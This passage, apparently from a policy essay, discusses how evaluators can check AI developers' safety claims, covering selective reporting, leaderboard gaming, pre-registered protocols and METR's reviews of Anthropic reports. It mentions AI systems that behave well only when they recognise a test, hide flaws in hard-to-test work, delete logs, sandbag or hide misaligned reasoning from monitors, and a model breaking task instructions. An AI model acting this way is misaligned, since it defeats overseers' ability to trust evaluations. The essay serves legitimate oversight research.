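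A later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, questions whether Shavell's result holds when the seller knows more than the buyer even before investigating. In that case, mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI developers are in this position because they trained the model and have watched how it behaves.

Heavier penalties for hiding results may not help much either. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studied sellers who must compensate buyers if they are caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. He found that sellers disclose less often when damages are larger or detection is more likely. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about. A fine paid to a regulator wouldn't have that effect, so the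 result may not carry over to AI, but it is a reason not to assume that bigger penalties always produce more disclosure.

A duty to disclose should therefore come with a duty to test. The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Where no law requires testing, an evaluator can get much the same effect by treating an untested system as one that has failed. Heron's owner then loses nothing by testing Heron, because it can't use the system unless it passes the test.

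### Choosing an easy test

A developer that has to test will still prefer some tests to others. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose a test in secret and can hide a bad result by pretending they have no result. In its everyday example, a PhD student submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job. She tells employers if the journal shows interest but says nothing if it rejects the paper, so employers who hear nothing can't tell whether she ever submitted it.

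Such a seller has some reason to pick a good test. Suppose the evaluator thinks the developer ran test A and estimates 0.4 if it hears nothing. Test B is better at identifying the worst systems, so an evaluator who knew the developer had run B would estimate only 0.3 after silence. The developer gains by secretly switching to B, because it can show B's good results and still receive 0.4 by withholding a bad one. An evaluator who expects this will lower its estimate for silence until the developer no longer gains by switching. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers end up preferring tests that are accurate and likely to produce a result.

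The seller cares only about separating the results it will show from those it will hide. A pass or fail does this as well as a detailed score, and sellers choose a pass mark that is too low. With *q* at 0.75, the developer would set it at 0.33, and a system that scored 0.34 would receive the same certificate as one that scored 0.99. A pass mark of about 0.58 would minimize the evaluator's average squared error. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make certificates more informative, and reduce spending on tests, by setting a minimum standard.

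They also find that sellers who already have good news about their product choose harder tests to set themselves apart. If Heron's owner proposes a tougher test than the evaluator asked for, the proposal is mildly encouraging even before anyone runs the test.

Leaving the choice to a commercial evaluator won't necessarily solve the problem. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a profit-maximising certifier and finds that it does best when only some sellers learn the quality of their goods. Sellers with bad results can then hide them by passing as sellers who don't know their quality. A regulator that wanted buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test that more sellers use. For AI, this suggests that the public may learn more from a rough test that every developer takes than from a precise one that only a few take.

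### Reporting the best of many runs

A developer can also run a good test several times and report only the best run. Suppose a test passes 90% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. A safe system is then 18 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a single run. An evaluator who initially thought the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be about 95% confident that it is safe after a single pass.

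If the developer ran the test ten times and showed only the best run, the same pass is much weaker evidence of safety, even though nobody changed the test or falsified a result. A safe system is almost certain to pass at least once. An unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each run, so its chance of passing at least one of ten independent runs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The pass now favours safety by only about 2.5 to 1, and the evaluator should be about 71% confident that the system is safe.

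If the evaluator saw the missing runs and learned that the system had passed once and failed nine times, the evidence would favour the view that it was unsafe by about 35 million to one. That figure depends on the runs being independent, but the evidence would clearly point towards the system being unsafe. A register that included repeated runs of the same test would reveal the nine failures, which is a good reason to include them.

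Without a register, the evaluator can make the test stricter, but to keep the overall false-pass rate at 5% over ten runs, each run may pass only about 0.5% of unsafe systems. The evaluator can also ask for one fresh run of the system the developer has chosen. If the developer can't repeat or hide that run, a pass is again 18 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, regardless of how many earlier runs the developer concealed.

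### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known AI case concerns a ranking of general quality rather than safety. On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and developers advertise high places on its leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

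*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten private versions in the first three months of 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, one developer tested 27 versions before it published a model that took second place.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model to see how much luck could matter. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097 with nine models in between. They also simulated the advantage of private testing, but their estimates are inconsistent. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing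 20 in another.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this. It says the simulated gain depends on a spread between versions that the researchers picked arbitrarily. In its own analysis, testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the published model. It also says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and any developer may enter several versions. Arena attributes the difference between the identical copies' scores to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap.

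Arena is right that the scores are noisy, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because the noise is why a developer benefits from entering several copies and publishing the highest score. Arena's point about new votes is much stronger, since a lucky score won't last if people keep testing the published model. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

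However, new votes don't reveal the scores that the developer left out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response on social media didn't address these scores, which he argues would help people judge how well a company builds useful models. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for instance to three at a time. Some of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a commercial interest in the rules. They disclosed this, and others can easily repeat the experiment with identical copies.

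Safety tests usually lack the protection that Arena describes. An evaluator typically accepts or rejects a claim once, before release, and thousands of new users don't then repeat the test, so a lucky pass can stand for as long as the model is in use. Arena makes a fair point that testing many versions helps a developer find its best one. But a developer that builds ten versions of Heron and picks the one with the safest results needs a fresh test to find out whether that version is actually the safest or just scored well by luck.

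Different versions of a model also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so 27 versions give a developer fewer than 27 independent chances. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) estimated that 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones across their scenarios. If the safety test above behaved roughly the same way, a pass picked from 27 versions would favour safety by between 4.4 to 1 and 1.6 to 1.

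The range is wide because outsiders can't observe how similar the hidden versions are. Even someone who has the versions can misjudge their similarity. In one family of models that Yang and Chen tested, the correlation between versions was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions but 0.46 for the score that would determine the ranking. That score gave equal weight to a large test and a small one, and most of the noise came from the small one.

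Yang and Chen therefore suggest calculating how many versions a developer could have tried before the published result stopped being convincing, rather than guessing how many it did try. An evaluator can do the same with a safety test. If it wants a pass to favour safety by at least 10 to 1, the test above meets that standard when the developer reports the better of two independent runs, but not the best of three. The evaluator then only has to judge whether the developer might have run the test three times.

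Hidden runs don't explain every unreliable ranking. The same paper also reports a check of 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had hidden anything. An evaluator should therefore check that a test is large enough before worrying about how often the developer ran it.

### When the evaluator keeps the test secret

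Evaluators sometimes have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions in advance, it can train the model on them, and the model may then pass without being any safer. Singh and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by training models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and testing them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions. When Arena data rose from 0% to 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard. That objection is reasonable, but many safety tests also use a fixed set of questions.

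Evaluators therefore have a good reason to keep their questions secret, especially when developers don't disclose how much their training data overlaps with published tests. But a developer that can't see the test can't check whether it is any good. Suppose an evaluator tells Heron's owner that its reviewers missed 12 of 400 secret flaws. The reviewers may have been careless, or the 12 "flaws" may have been harmless code that the evaluator mislabelled. The company would have to take the evaluator's word for it.

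An evaluator can also report selectively. In the example above, a safe system passes 90% of the time, so it has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten independent runs. An evaluator that wanted a reputation for catching dangerous systems could run the test ten times and publish only a failure. A register should therefore cover the evaluator's tests as well as the developer's. The developer has reason to be suspicious if the evaluator won't say how many tests it ran.

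The two sides can solve much of the problem without revealing the whole test. The evaluator could write 400 questions, show the developer a random 100 and use only the other 300 for the test. If 20 of the 400 were faulty, the chance that the developer would see none of them would be below 1%. Somebody other than the evaluator should draw the sample, because the evaluator could pick the best questions. After the verdict, the evaluator could also show the developer the questions its system failed and replace them before the next test. The evaluator would have to write some new questions, but a developer with a sound system would have a way to prove that the test was wrong.

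If the questions are too dangerous to show, for example because they describe how to make a weapon, a third party that both sides trust could inspect them instead. The inspector would need to be expert enough to recognise a bad question and have no stake in the result. Few people meet both conditions, for the same reason that good evaluators are scarce.

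## Agreeing on tests and thresholds before the results are known

Heron's owner and its evaluator agreed on the wording of their claim, but not on how many planted flaws the reviewers may miss in a new test before the claim fails. Suppose they run the test before settling this, and the reviewers miss one of 3,000 planted flaws. The company can argue that this is well below the one in a thousand it promised. The evaluator can reply that if the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, the reviewers would still miss at most one flaw about 20% of the time. Both arguments are sound, and neither side has a reason to give way because each now knows which threshold favors it.

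Before the test, neither side knows for certain which rule will help it, so they can agree more easily. Fixing the rule in advance also keeps the chance of wrongly passing at the level they agreed on. Suppose they agree that the company passes if its reviewers miss nothing in 3,000 trials. The reviewers miss one flaw, and the company proposes another 1,742 trials, passing if there are no more misses. One miss in 4,742 trials would have met the same standard if they had planned that test from the start. But even if nobody cheats, reviewers who really miss one flaw in a thousand would pass this two-step test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

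An evaluator with good reason to keep its questions secret can still commit in advance to the number of questions, the scoring and the pass mark.

An evaluator following a fixed plan should still report surprises, such as Heron deleting its own logs during the test. But people who search freely for long enough will find something odd in almost any system. One workable rule is that an unplanned finding settles the claim only if it directly contradicts the claim. Otherwise, the company must run a new, planned test of that point.

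### What a protocol has to settle

A test protocol is the written plan that both sides accept before testing starts. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on its tests of that model, shows why each of the following six items matters. Many of the tests are "rule-out" tests, in which a low score is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

1. The tests, and the version of the system they apply to. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey about the model, but some of the staff's experience was with earlier versions.
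2. The effort spent drawing out the model's full ability. One task was to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold gain represents about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold gain about 40. The same model therefore looks capable of less than a day's work or more than a week's, depending on the scaffold. A protocol could set a budget of engineers' time and computing power, and let the evaluator try a scaffold of its own.
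3. The sample size. Anthropic ran 30 trials of each automated evaluation in this group, but surveyed only 16 people.
4. The pass mark, and whether it applies to the average or the best run. On one forecasting task, Opus 4.6 beat the expert standard in a single trial. Anthropic reports the highest score in most of these evaluations. That is the cautious choice for a dangerous ability, though a misleading one on a safety test.
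5. Invalid runs. In two parts of the code-speeding evaluation, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions had ruled out. If Anthropic discarded those runs, the model would look less capable. In Heron's case, the company might want to discard a missed flaw because a fire alarm interrupted the reviewer. Somebody who doesn't know whether the reviewer caught the flaw should make that decision.
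6. What happens after a failure. The developer may have to change the system, give up part of the claim or wait before trying again, and any new attempt needs fresh questions.

The last item is easy to forget even when the threshold is clear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the result of a set of research tasks with a rule-out threshold of 0.6, based on their designer's judgement. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic still concluded that the model was far from able to automate its research, because the company no longer relied on its automated tests to rule this out. That conclusion may well have been correct, since a model can do well on short, tidy tasks and still be a poor researcher. But nobody outside the company could have known beforehand what crossing the threshold would lead to.

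Anthropic called its case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

### What a test without failures shows

If a system fails 1% of the time, its chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A system that fails more often has a smaller chance. So if a system gets through 300 trials without a failure, the parties can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper limit, giving 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000.

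The 95% describes the test rather than the system. It means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most about 5% of the time.

A rule that allows no failures is simple, but a good system can fail it. Suppose Heron's reviewers miss only one flaw in 10,000, ten times better than the company promised. In a test with 3,000 flaws, they would still miss at least one, and so fail, about a quarter of the time. The two sides can make this less likely by running more trials and allowing a miss or two. Each row of the table keeps the false-pass rate at 5% for reviewers who miss one flaw in a thousand.

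| Misses allowed | Trials | Chance that reviewers who miss one in 10,000 pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

A company that is confident in its reviewers should be willing to pay for the larger test. The evaluator loses nothing by agreeing to it, as long as they choose the row before the test begins.

These figures assume independent trials. If an engineer invents ten kinds of flaw and plants 30 near-copies of each, the reviewers may catch all 300 because they recognise the ten kinds. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 26%.

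The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose 5% of the code Heron writes at work is urgent fixes that reviewers check late at night, and the test included none. If tired reviewers miss a fifth of the flaws in urgent fixes, they miss at least 1% of flaws overall, ten times the promised rate, and more daytime trials would not reveal this.

The problem is worse if Heron is trying to cause harm. If it can recognise urgent fixes, it could put all its flaws in them, and the reviewers would then miss a fifth of everything it planted. Heron might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. More trials of the same kind don't help with either problem. The company needs to plant flaws unannounced in a random sample of real work, including the parts that are awkward to test, and exclude from its claim any work it can't sample.

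### A threshold that makes bluffing unprofitable

The 5% false-pass rate is a convention, and it may be far too high when a developer has a lot to gain from passing. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) suggest choosing the rate so that a company with a bad product would lose money by applying. Tetenov (2016) had earlier tied a test's error rate to what the applicant stands to gain.

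Their example is a drug company that can pay $10 million for a trial. An effective drug passes 80% of the time and an ineffective one 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work expects to collect $5 million from a trial that costs $10 million, so it stays away. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to collect $50 million, so it applies. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will be ineffective. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger payoff attracts companies with ineffective drugs. If the regulator cuts the false-pass rate to 0.5%, these companies again expect to lose money and stay away.

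In general, a company that knows its product is bad will stay away only if:

> false-pass rate < cost of the test ÷ gain from passing

Suppose an AI developer pays $5 million for a safety test and would gain $500 million by passing. The false-pass rate has to be below 1% for a developer with an unsafe system to lose money on average by taking the test. At 5%, that developer would make an average profit of $20 million. If "unsafe" means failing at least 1% of the time, a test that allows no failures needs 459 trials to bring the false-pass rate below 1%, while 300 trials would only bring it just below 5%.

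Bates and colleagues applied the rule to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval process, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million. When the FDA requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.0625% chance of approval, and a company would lose $44 million on average by submitting one that would earn $10 billion if approved. If one success out of two trials were enough, the company would gain $444 million on average. The FDA doesn't usually accept evidence that weak, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

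Bates and colleagues also propose allowing the applicant a larger profit as the evidence gets stronger, rather than making approval all or nothing. They measure the evidence with an "e-value", a score that averages no more than 1 if the product is bad. For a system that may fail 1% of the time, the score could start at 1, rise by a factor of 1/0.99 after each successful trial and drop to zero after a failure. It reaches about 20 after 300 successes. The developer may earn up to the score multiplied by the $5 million cost of the test, which is about $102 million after 300 successes and just over $500 million after 459. Because the score averages no more than 1 for an unsafe system, its developer can't expect to profit at any stage.

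A staged release could serve a similar purpose, though nobody limits an AI developer's profits in this way. Heron might start with 50 engineers and reach the rest of the company only after more trials. If the two sides agree beforehand on a scoring rule like this one, they can also look at the results as they come in.

### Where the incentive rule fails for AI

The rule assumes that a developer knows whether its system is safe. AI developers often don't, and the rule does nothing to deter one that wrongly believes its system is safe. Suppose a developer thinks its system has only a 10% chance of being safe, and that a safe system passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time. Its overall chance of passing is 9.9%, which is worth almost $50 million, so it will pay $5 million to try. If the developer's estimate is right, about 9% of such systems that pass will be unsafe. A strict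 pass mark still catches most of the unsafe systems here, but it doesn't deter their developers from applying.

The rule works only if a developer that skips the test also forgoes the benefits of passing. A drug company can't sell a new drug without approval, but most AI developers can release a model without passing an outside test. A law, a customer or the developer's own binding commitment must therefore require them to pass.

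The cost in the formula includes only what the developer would save by not applying, so it excludes money already spent on training the model. If the test costs only $50,000, the false-pass rate has to be below 0.01%, which few AI tests could achieve. With the original $5 million test, requiring a $20 million deposit that the developer loses if its model fails would raise the acceptable false-pass rate from 1% to about 4.8%. The evaluator shouldn't keep the deposit, because it would then profit when a model fails.

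The gain is also hard to estimate. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), a related analysis of the FDA, assumes for simplicity that a company earns the full reward even when its approved drug doesn't work. An unsafe AI system might cost its developer a lot in lawsuits and lost customers, which would make the rule stricter than necessary. But being first with a powerful model might be worth far more than its early sales.

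Attitudes to risk matter too. Bates and colleagues assume that companies care only about average profit, but show that bad applicants that dislike risk will also stay away, although some good applicants may too. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends the analysis to companies with different attitudes to risk. The dangerous case is a developer close to bankruptcy, which may gamble on a test with a negative average return because it has little left to lose.

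The most serious problem is that the false-pass rate may be unknown. Statisticians can calculate how often a placebo will appear to work in a well-run drug trial, but they can't calculate how often an unsafe model will pass if it recognises tests. A model that behaves well only under observation might pass every time, and then no pass mark would deter its developer from submitting it.

Making the test ever stricter isn't a good solution because it also rejects safe systems. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) models a regulator that tries to limit both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections while companies decide whether to apply. For AI, the cost-and-gain rule is therefore best used as a warning. If a developer stands to gain $500 million from passing a $5 million test with a 5% false-pass rate, the evaluator should not treat its willingness to take the test as a sign of confidence.

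### How the FDA agrees on trials in advance

Drug regulation has a process for agreeing on a trial's design before the results are known. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) explains how a company and the agency agree on the design and size of a trial that the company will later use to seek approval. The company normally meets the agency first, then submits the full protocol with its planned statistical analysis and specific questions. The FDA has 45 days to review it. A trial that has already begun doesn't qualify.

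An agreement with the FDA covers the critical elements of a trial's design, such as which patients may enter, the dose, the outcome measured and the analysis, but not necessarily every detail. If the two sides can't agree, the company receives a "No Agreement" letter. CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments* reports that the company can then run the trial anyway, reply in writing or ask for another meeting.

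The agreement binds the regulator as well as the company. The FDA can change its position on the critical elements only if, after the trial begins, it identifies a "substantial scientific issue" that is essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. According to CenterWatch, the agency has issued more than 1,000 agreements since 1997 and withdrawn fewer than 1% of them.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* points out that a company can lose the FDA's agreement even when its trial ran as planned and met its objectives, for example because doctors have changed how they diagnose or treat the disease. Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail* (2009) reported that the next renewal of the programme might play down the word "agreement". Pink Sheet later reported that the FDA had withdrawn its agreement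 with the drug company Amarin on a trial called ANCHOR because the agency no longer accepted that lower levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, were good evidence of a lower risk of heart disease.

Even a successful trial under an agreement doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA still judges the application as a whole. An AI evaluator should make the same distinction. It can promise that 4,742 trials with at most one miss will satisfy its standard for Heron's review process, without promising to accept the whole safety case.

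An AI protocol needs an exception for new scientific findings too. If somebody discovers halfway through testing that Heron can recognise planted flaws, neither side should have to pretend the test still works. The exception should require a specific new finding, a written explanation and, ideally, a decision by someone with no stake in the result. Otherwise either side could use it to escape an inconvenient test.

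The FDA can insist on all this because companies need its approval, and a private evaluator usually has no such power. Timing is also harder in AI, because a drug stays the same during a trial, whereas a developer may change its model several times in the 45 days the FDA takes to read a protocol. Developers and evaluators could deal with the timing problem by agreeing on one protocol for a series of models and changing only the questions for each model.

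### METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) shows how much an evaluator and a developer can dispute when they haven't first agreed on a protocol.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so couldn't automate research in AI or, by extension, in other important fields. Its automated tests had mostly become too easy for the model to be useful as evidence, so the company relied mainly on a survey. The survey asked 16 technical staff whether three months of improvements to the model's scaffold and tools could make it a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher.

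Anthropic reported that 11 people at first said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Several of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

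One of the five had never said so. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". This made the published result inaccurate, though it may have been a fair guess about what the person thought. Fifteen people had given an answer below the threshold, and one had not directly answered the question.

The answers also provided very little information, because the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have put the chance of a dangerous ability at 40%, which is hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

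METR had other objections to the survey. In the title and opening lines, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and it put the key question in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but thought staff might find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey. Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

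Two objections concerned the argument rather than the survey. The first was that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for instance by running every experiment while humans choose the direction. The second was that Anthropic had not explicitly argued that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared non-public material. By then the survey was over and the model was on the market. METR sent a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of the review, one addressing Anthropic's report as it stood and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections. The second left out the complaint about the miscounted answer and a smaller one, that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey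 question. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate to show this. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. This later evidence supports the conclusion, but the months of public use can't justify the original decision to release the model, because nobody had that evidence in February.

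### Which disputes a protocol would have prevented

METR labelled each issue "minor" or "significant". It found no "critical" issues, meaning none severe enough to make it reject the conclusion. The table describes what would have happened if the two sides had agreed on a protocol before the survey.

| Dispute | METR's rating | Would a protocol have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | Significant | Yes, by allowing any percentage or adding "under 1%" |
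| A missing answer counted as "no" | Significant | Yes, with a rule for missing answers |
| Anthropic followed up with only five people | Minor | Yes, by following up with everyone or no one |
| The title and wording were leading | Minor | Yes, if METR had read the draft survey |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Yes, by agreeing on a sample size |
| The report left out "modest" | Minor | Yes, by fixing the wording of the result |
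| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant | No, but Anthropic could have planned other evidence |
| Partial automation could also be dangerous | Significant | No, because this concerns the claim |
| AI research may not be a good proxy for other fields | Significant | No, because this needs a separate argument |

A protocol would therefore have prevented six of the nine disputes, including two of the five significant ones. Most of the fixes would have taken little effort. An evaluator could have spotted the problem with the lowest answer in a few minutes, but by March the only remedy was to run a new survey.

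The protocol would also have needed a pass mark. Anthropic says it had no "prespecified rule-out threshold" for the survey, although it would have expected a model with the ability to receive "many" positive answers across most or all areas of its work. It is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as "many". If Anthropic had set the threshold at eight beforehand, it could have reported the five initial positive answers openly and reached the same conclusion without having to explain why they didn't count.

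In *Claude Opus 4.6*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the release was justified but responded "Yikes" to the reliance on a staff survey. Surveys can still be useful, because staff see how a model handles long, messy work that is hard to turn into a test. But this one covered only 16 people. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had clearly said no, up to about 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed, by the same calculation as for the 300 trials.

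The three remaining disputes would have come up earlier, while Anthropic could still collect different evidence. The dispute about partial automation soon became more pressing. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was seeing signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. METR had recommended tracking earlier warning signs, such as how efficiently developers turn computing power into better models and how much they spend on AI research. Before the next model is ready to test, Anthropic and an evaluator could agree on how to measure these signs and what level would call for stronger safeguards.

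## Checking statements that only the developer can confirm

Evaluators can't confirm every part of a safety case with a test protocol. The rewritten claim about Heron depends partly on the company's promise that a human will review every piece of code before use, and evaluators who run Heron on their own computers can't tell whether that happens. Other parts of a safety case depend on how the developer trained the model, which outsiders almost never see.

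An evaluator can check such statements in five main ways. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are a written answer, an attestation, original records, private interviews with staff, and independent re-measurement.

### What each method can catch

Suppose the evaluator asks whether anyone used Heron's code without review in March, and the company answers "No." A precise question may prompt somebody at the company to check, but the evaluator will notice a wrong answer only if it conflicts with something they already know. Similarly, Reuters reported that after METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI told them it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

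In an attestation, a named executive formally states that the answer is true, and the company can be held to account if it isn't. This gives the executive a reason to ask the engineers before signing, which may uncover an honest mistake. An attestation is less effective against a deliberate lie unless someone is likely to discover it. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" also weakens an attestation, because an executive who asked nobody could truthfully sign it.

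With the original records, the evaluator can check a claim directly. If 1% of Heron's code skipped review, a random sample of 300 pieces has a 95% chance of including at least one unreviewed piece. The evaluator should draw the sample from the code in use, because the review log lists only code that somebody reviewed. The evaluator can't tell from the records whether a reviewer clicked "approve" without reading the code, and the company could alter or omit records.

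A private interview can uncover habits that leave no record. A reviewer might mention that the team approves everything unread on Friday evenings, and the evaluator would then know which log entries to examine. Interviews miss whatever the employee doesn't know or is afraid to say.

Repeating a measurement depends least on the company's honesty. The evaluator could plant flaws unannounced and count how many pass review and go into use. However, this can't measure what reviewers did months earlier. Repeating a large training run would usually be far too expensive, but an evaluator could repeat parts of it, for example by running the original scoring program on saved outputs to find out which behaviour was rewarded.

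This order is only a rough guide. A complete log is better evidence than an interview with somebody who joined last week.

### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how an evaluator tried to check what the developer told it.

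METR began with an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions on which its assessment would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its performance on dangerous abilities.
- Anthropic had no known reason to think the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, was misleading. In particular, training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming.
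- The model did not do large amounts of hidden computation between one piece of visible text and the next.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any stage of training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- METR knew about every special tool or technique that would make the model substantially more capable, and had enough access to get results comparable to the best Anthropic had seen.

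METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

Several of the assumptions concern only what the developer knows. A company that had never looked for misleading reasoning could truthfully confirm that it had "no known reason" to suspect any. The assumption about underperformance avoids this problem because it also requires monitoring that should have detected the behaviour. An evaluator could add the same condition to every statement that something is "not known".

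After reading the answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more detail on five subjects.

| Request | Anthropic's response | What METR could check |
|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors | Shared evidence | METR considered testing the monitors on its own data, but the behaviours in the data were too different |
| A "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic did about it | Shared evidence | No independent test reported |
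| How much more "effective compute" went into the newer models | A little about the method at first, more later | METR could not directly verify the estimates |
| How much training might have discouraged the model from revealing its reasoning | "Negligible" at first, then possibly not negligible | Anthropic found the error when it investigated further |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it | Its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and it had received no relevant reports of non-compliance | No independent check reported |

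The request about training pressure was the most productive. If training penalises a model for writing "I will cheat here", the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop writing about it. In the second case, anyone who reads its reasoning to look for bad intentions would find less than they should. Anthropic initially told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

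The correction affected METR's assessment. One of the three significant issues in the published review is that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without ever reasoning about it in writing, a worry METR bases partly on the training pressure. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications. Asking for detail worked here because the company was willing to look again. A company that already knew the true answer and wanted to hide it could have answered "negligible" again.

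METR had less success checking effective compute, an estimate of how much computing power would match a model's performance if training methods had not improved. Anthropic used this estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from earlier models. METR considered it material to its assessment but had to accept figures it couldn't directly verify. However, METR had run its own tests of the tasks Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 could complete, so its view of their abilities did not depend on Anthropic's figures alone.

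METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, so that it could compare their accounts with those answers. Anthropic posted an open call for knowledgeable volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR privately contact the volunteers and other employees. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed only one person. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee is unlikely to have first-hand knowledge of all ten assumptions.

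METR had also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. This check is useful and takes little effort, but employees who have read the official answers may repeat them in an interview. An evaluator that wants to use both checks should finish the interviews before employees see the answers.

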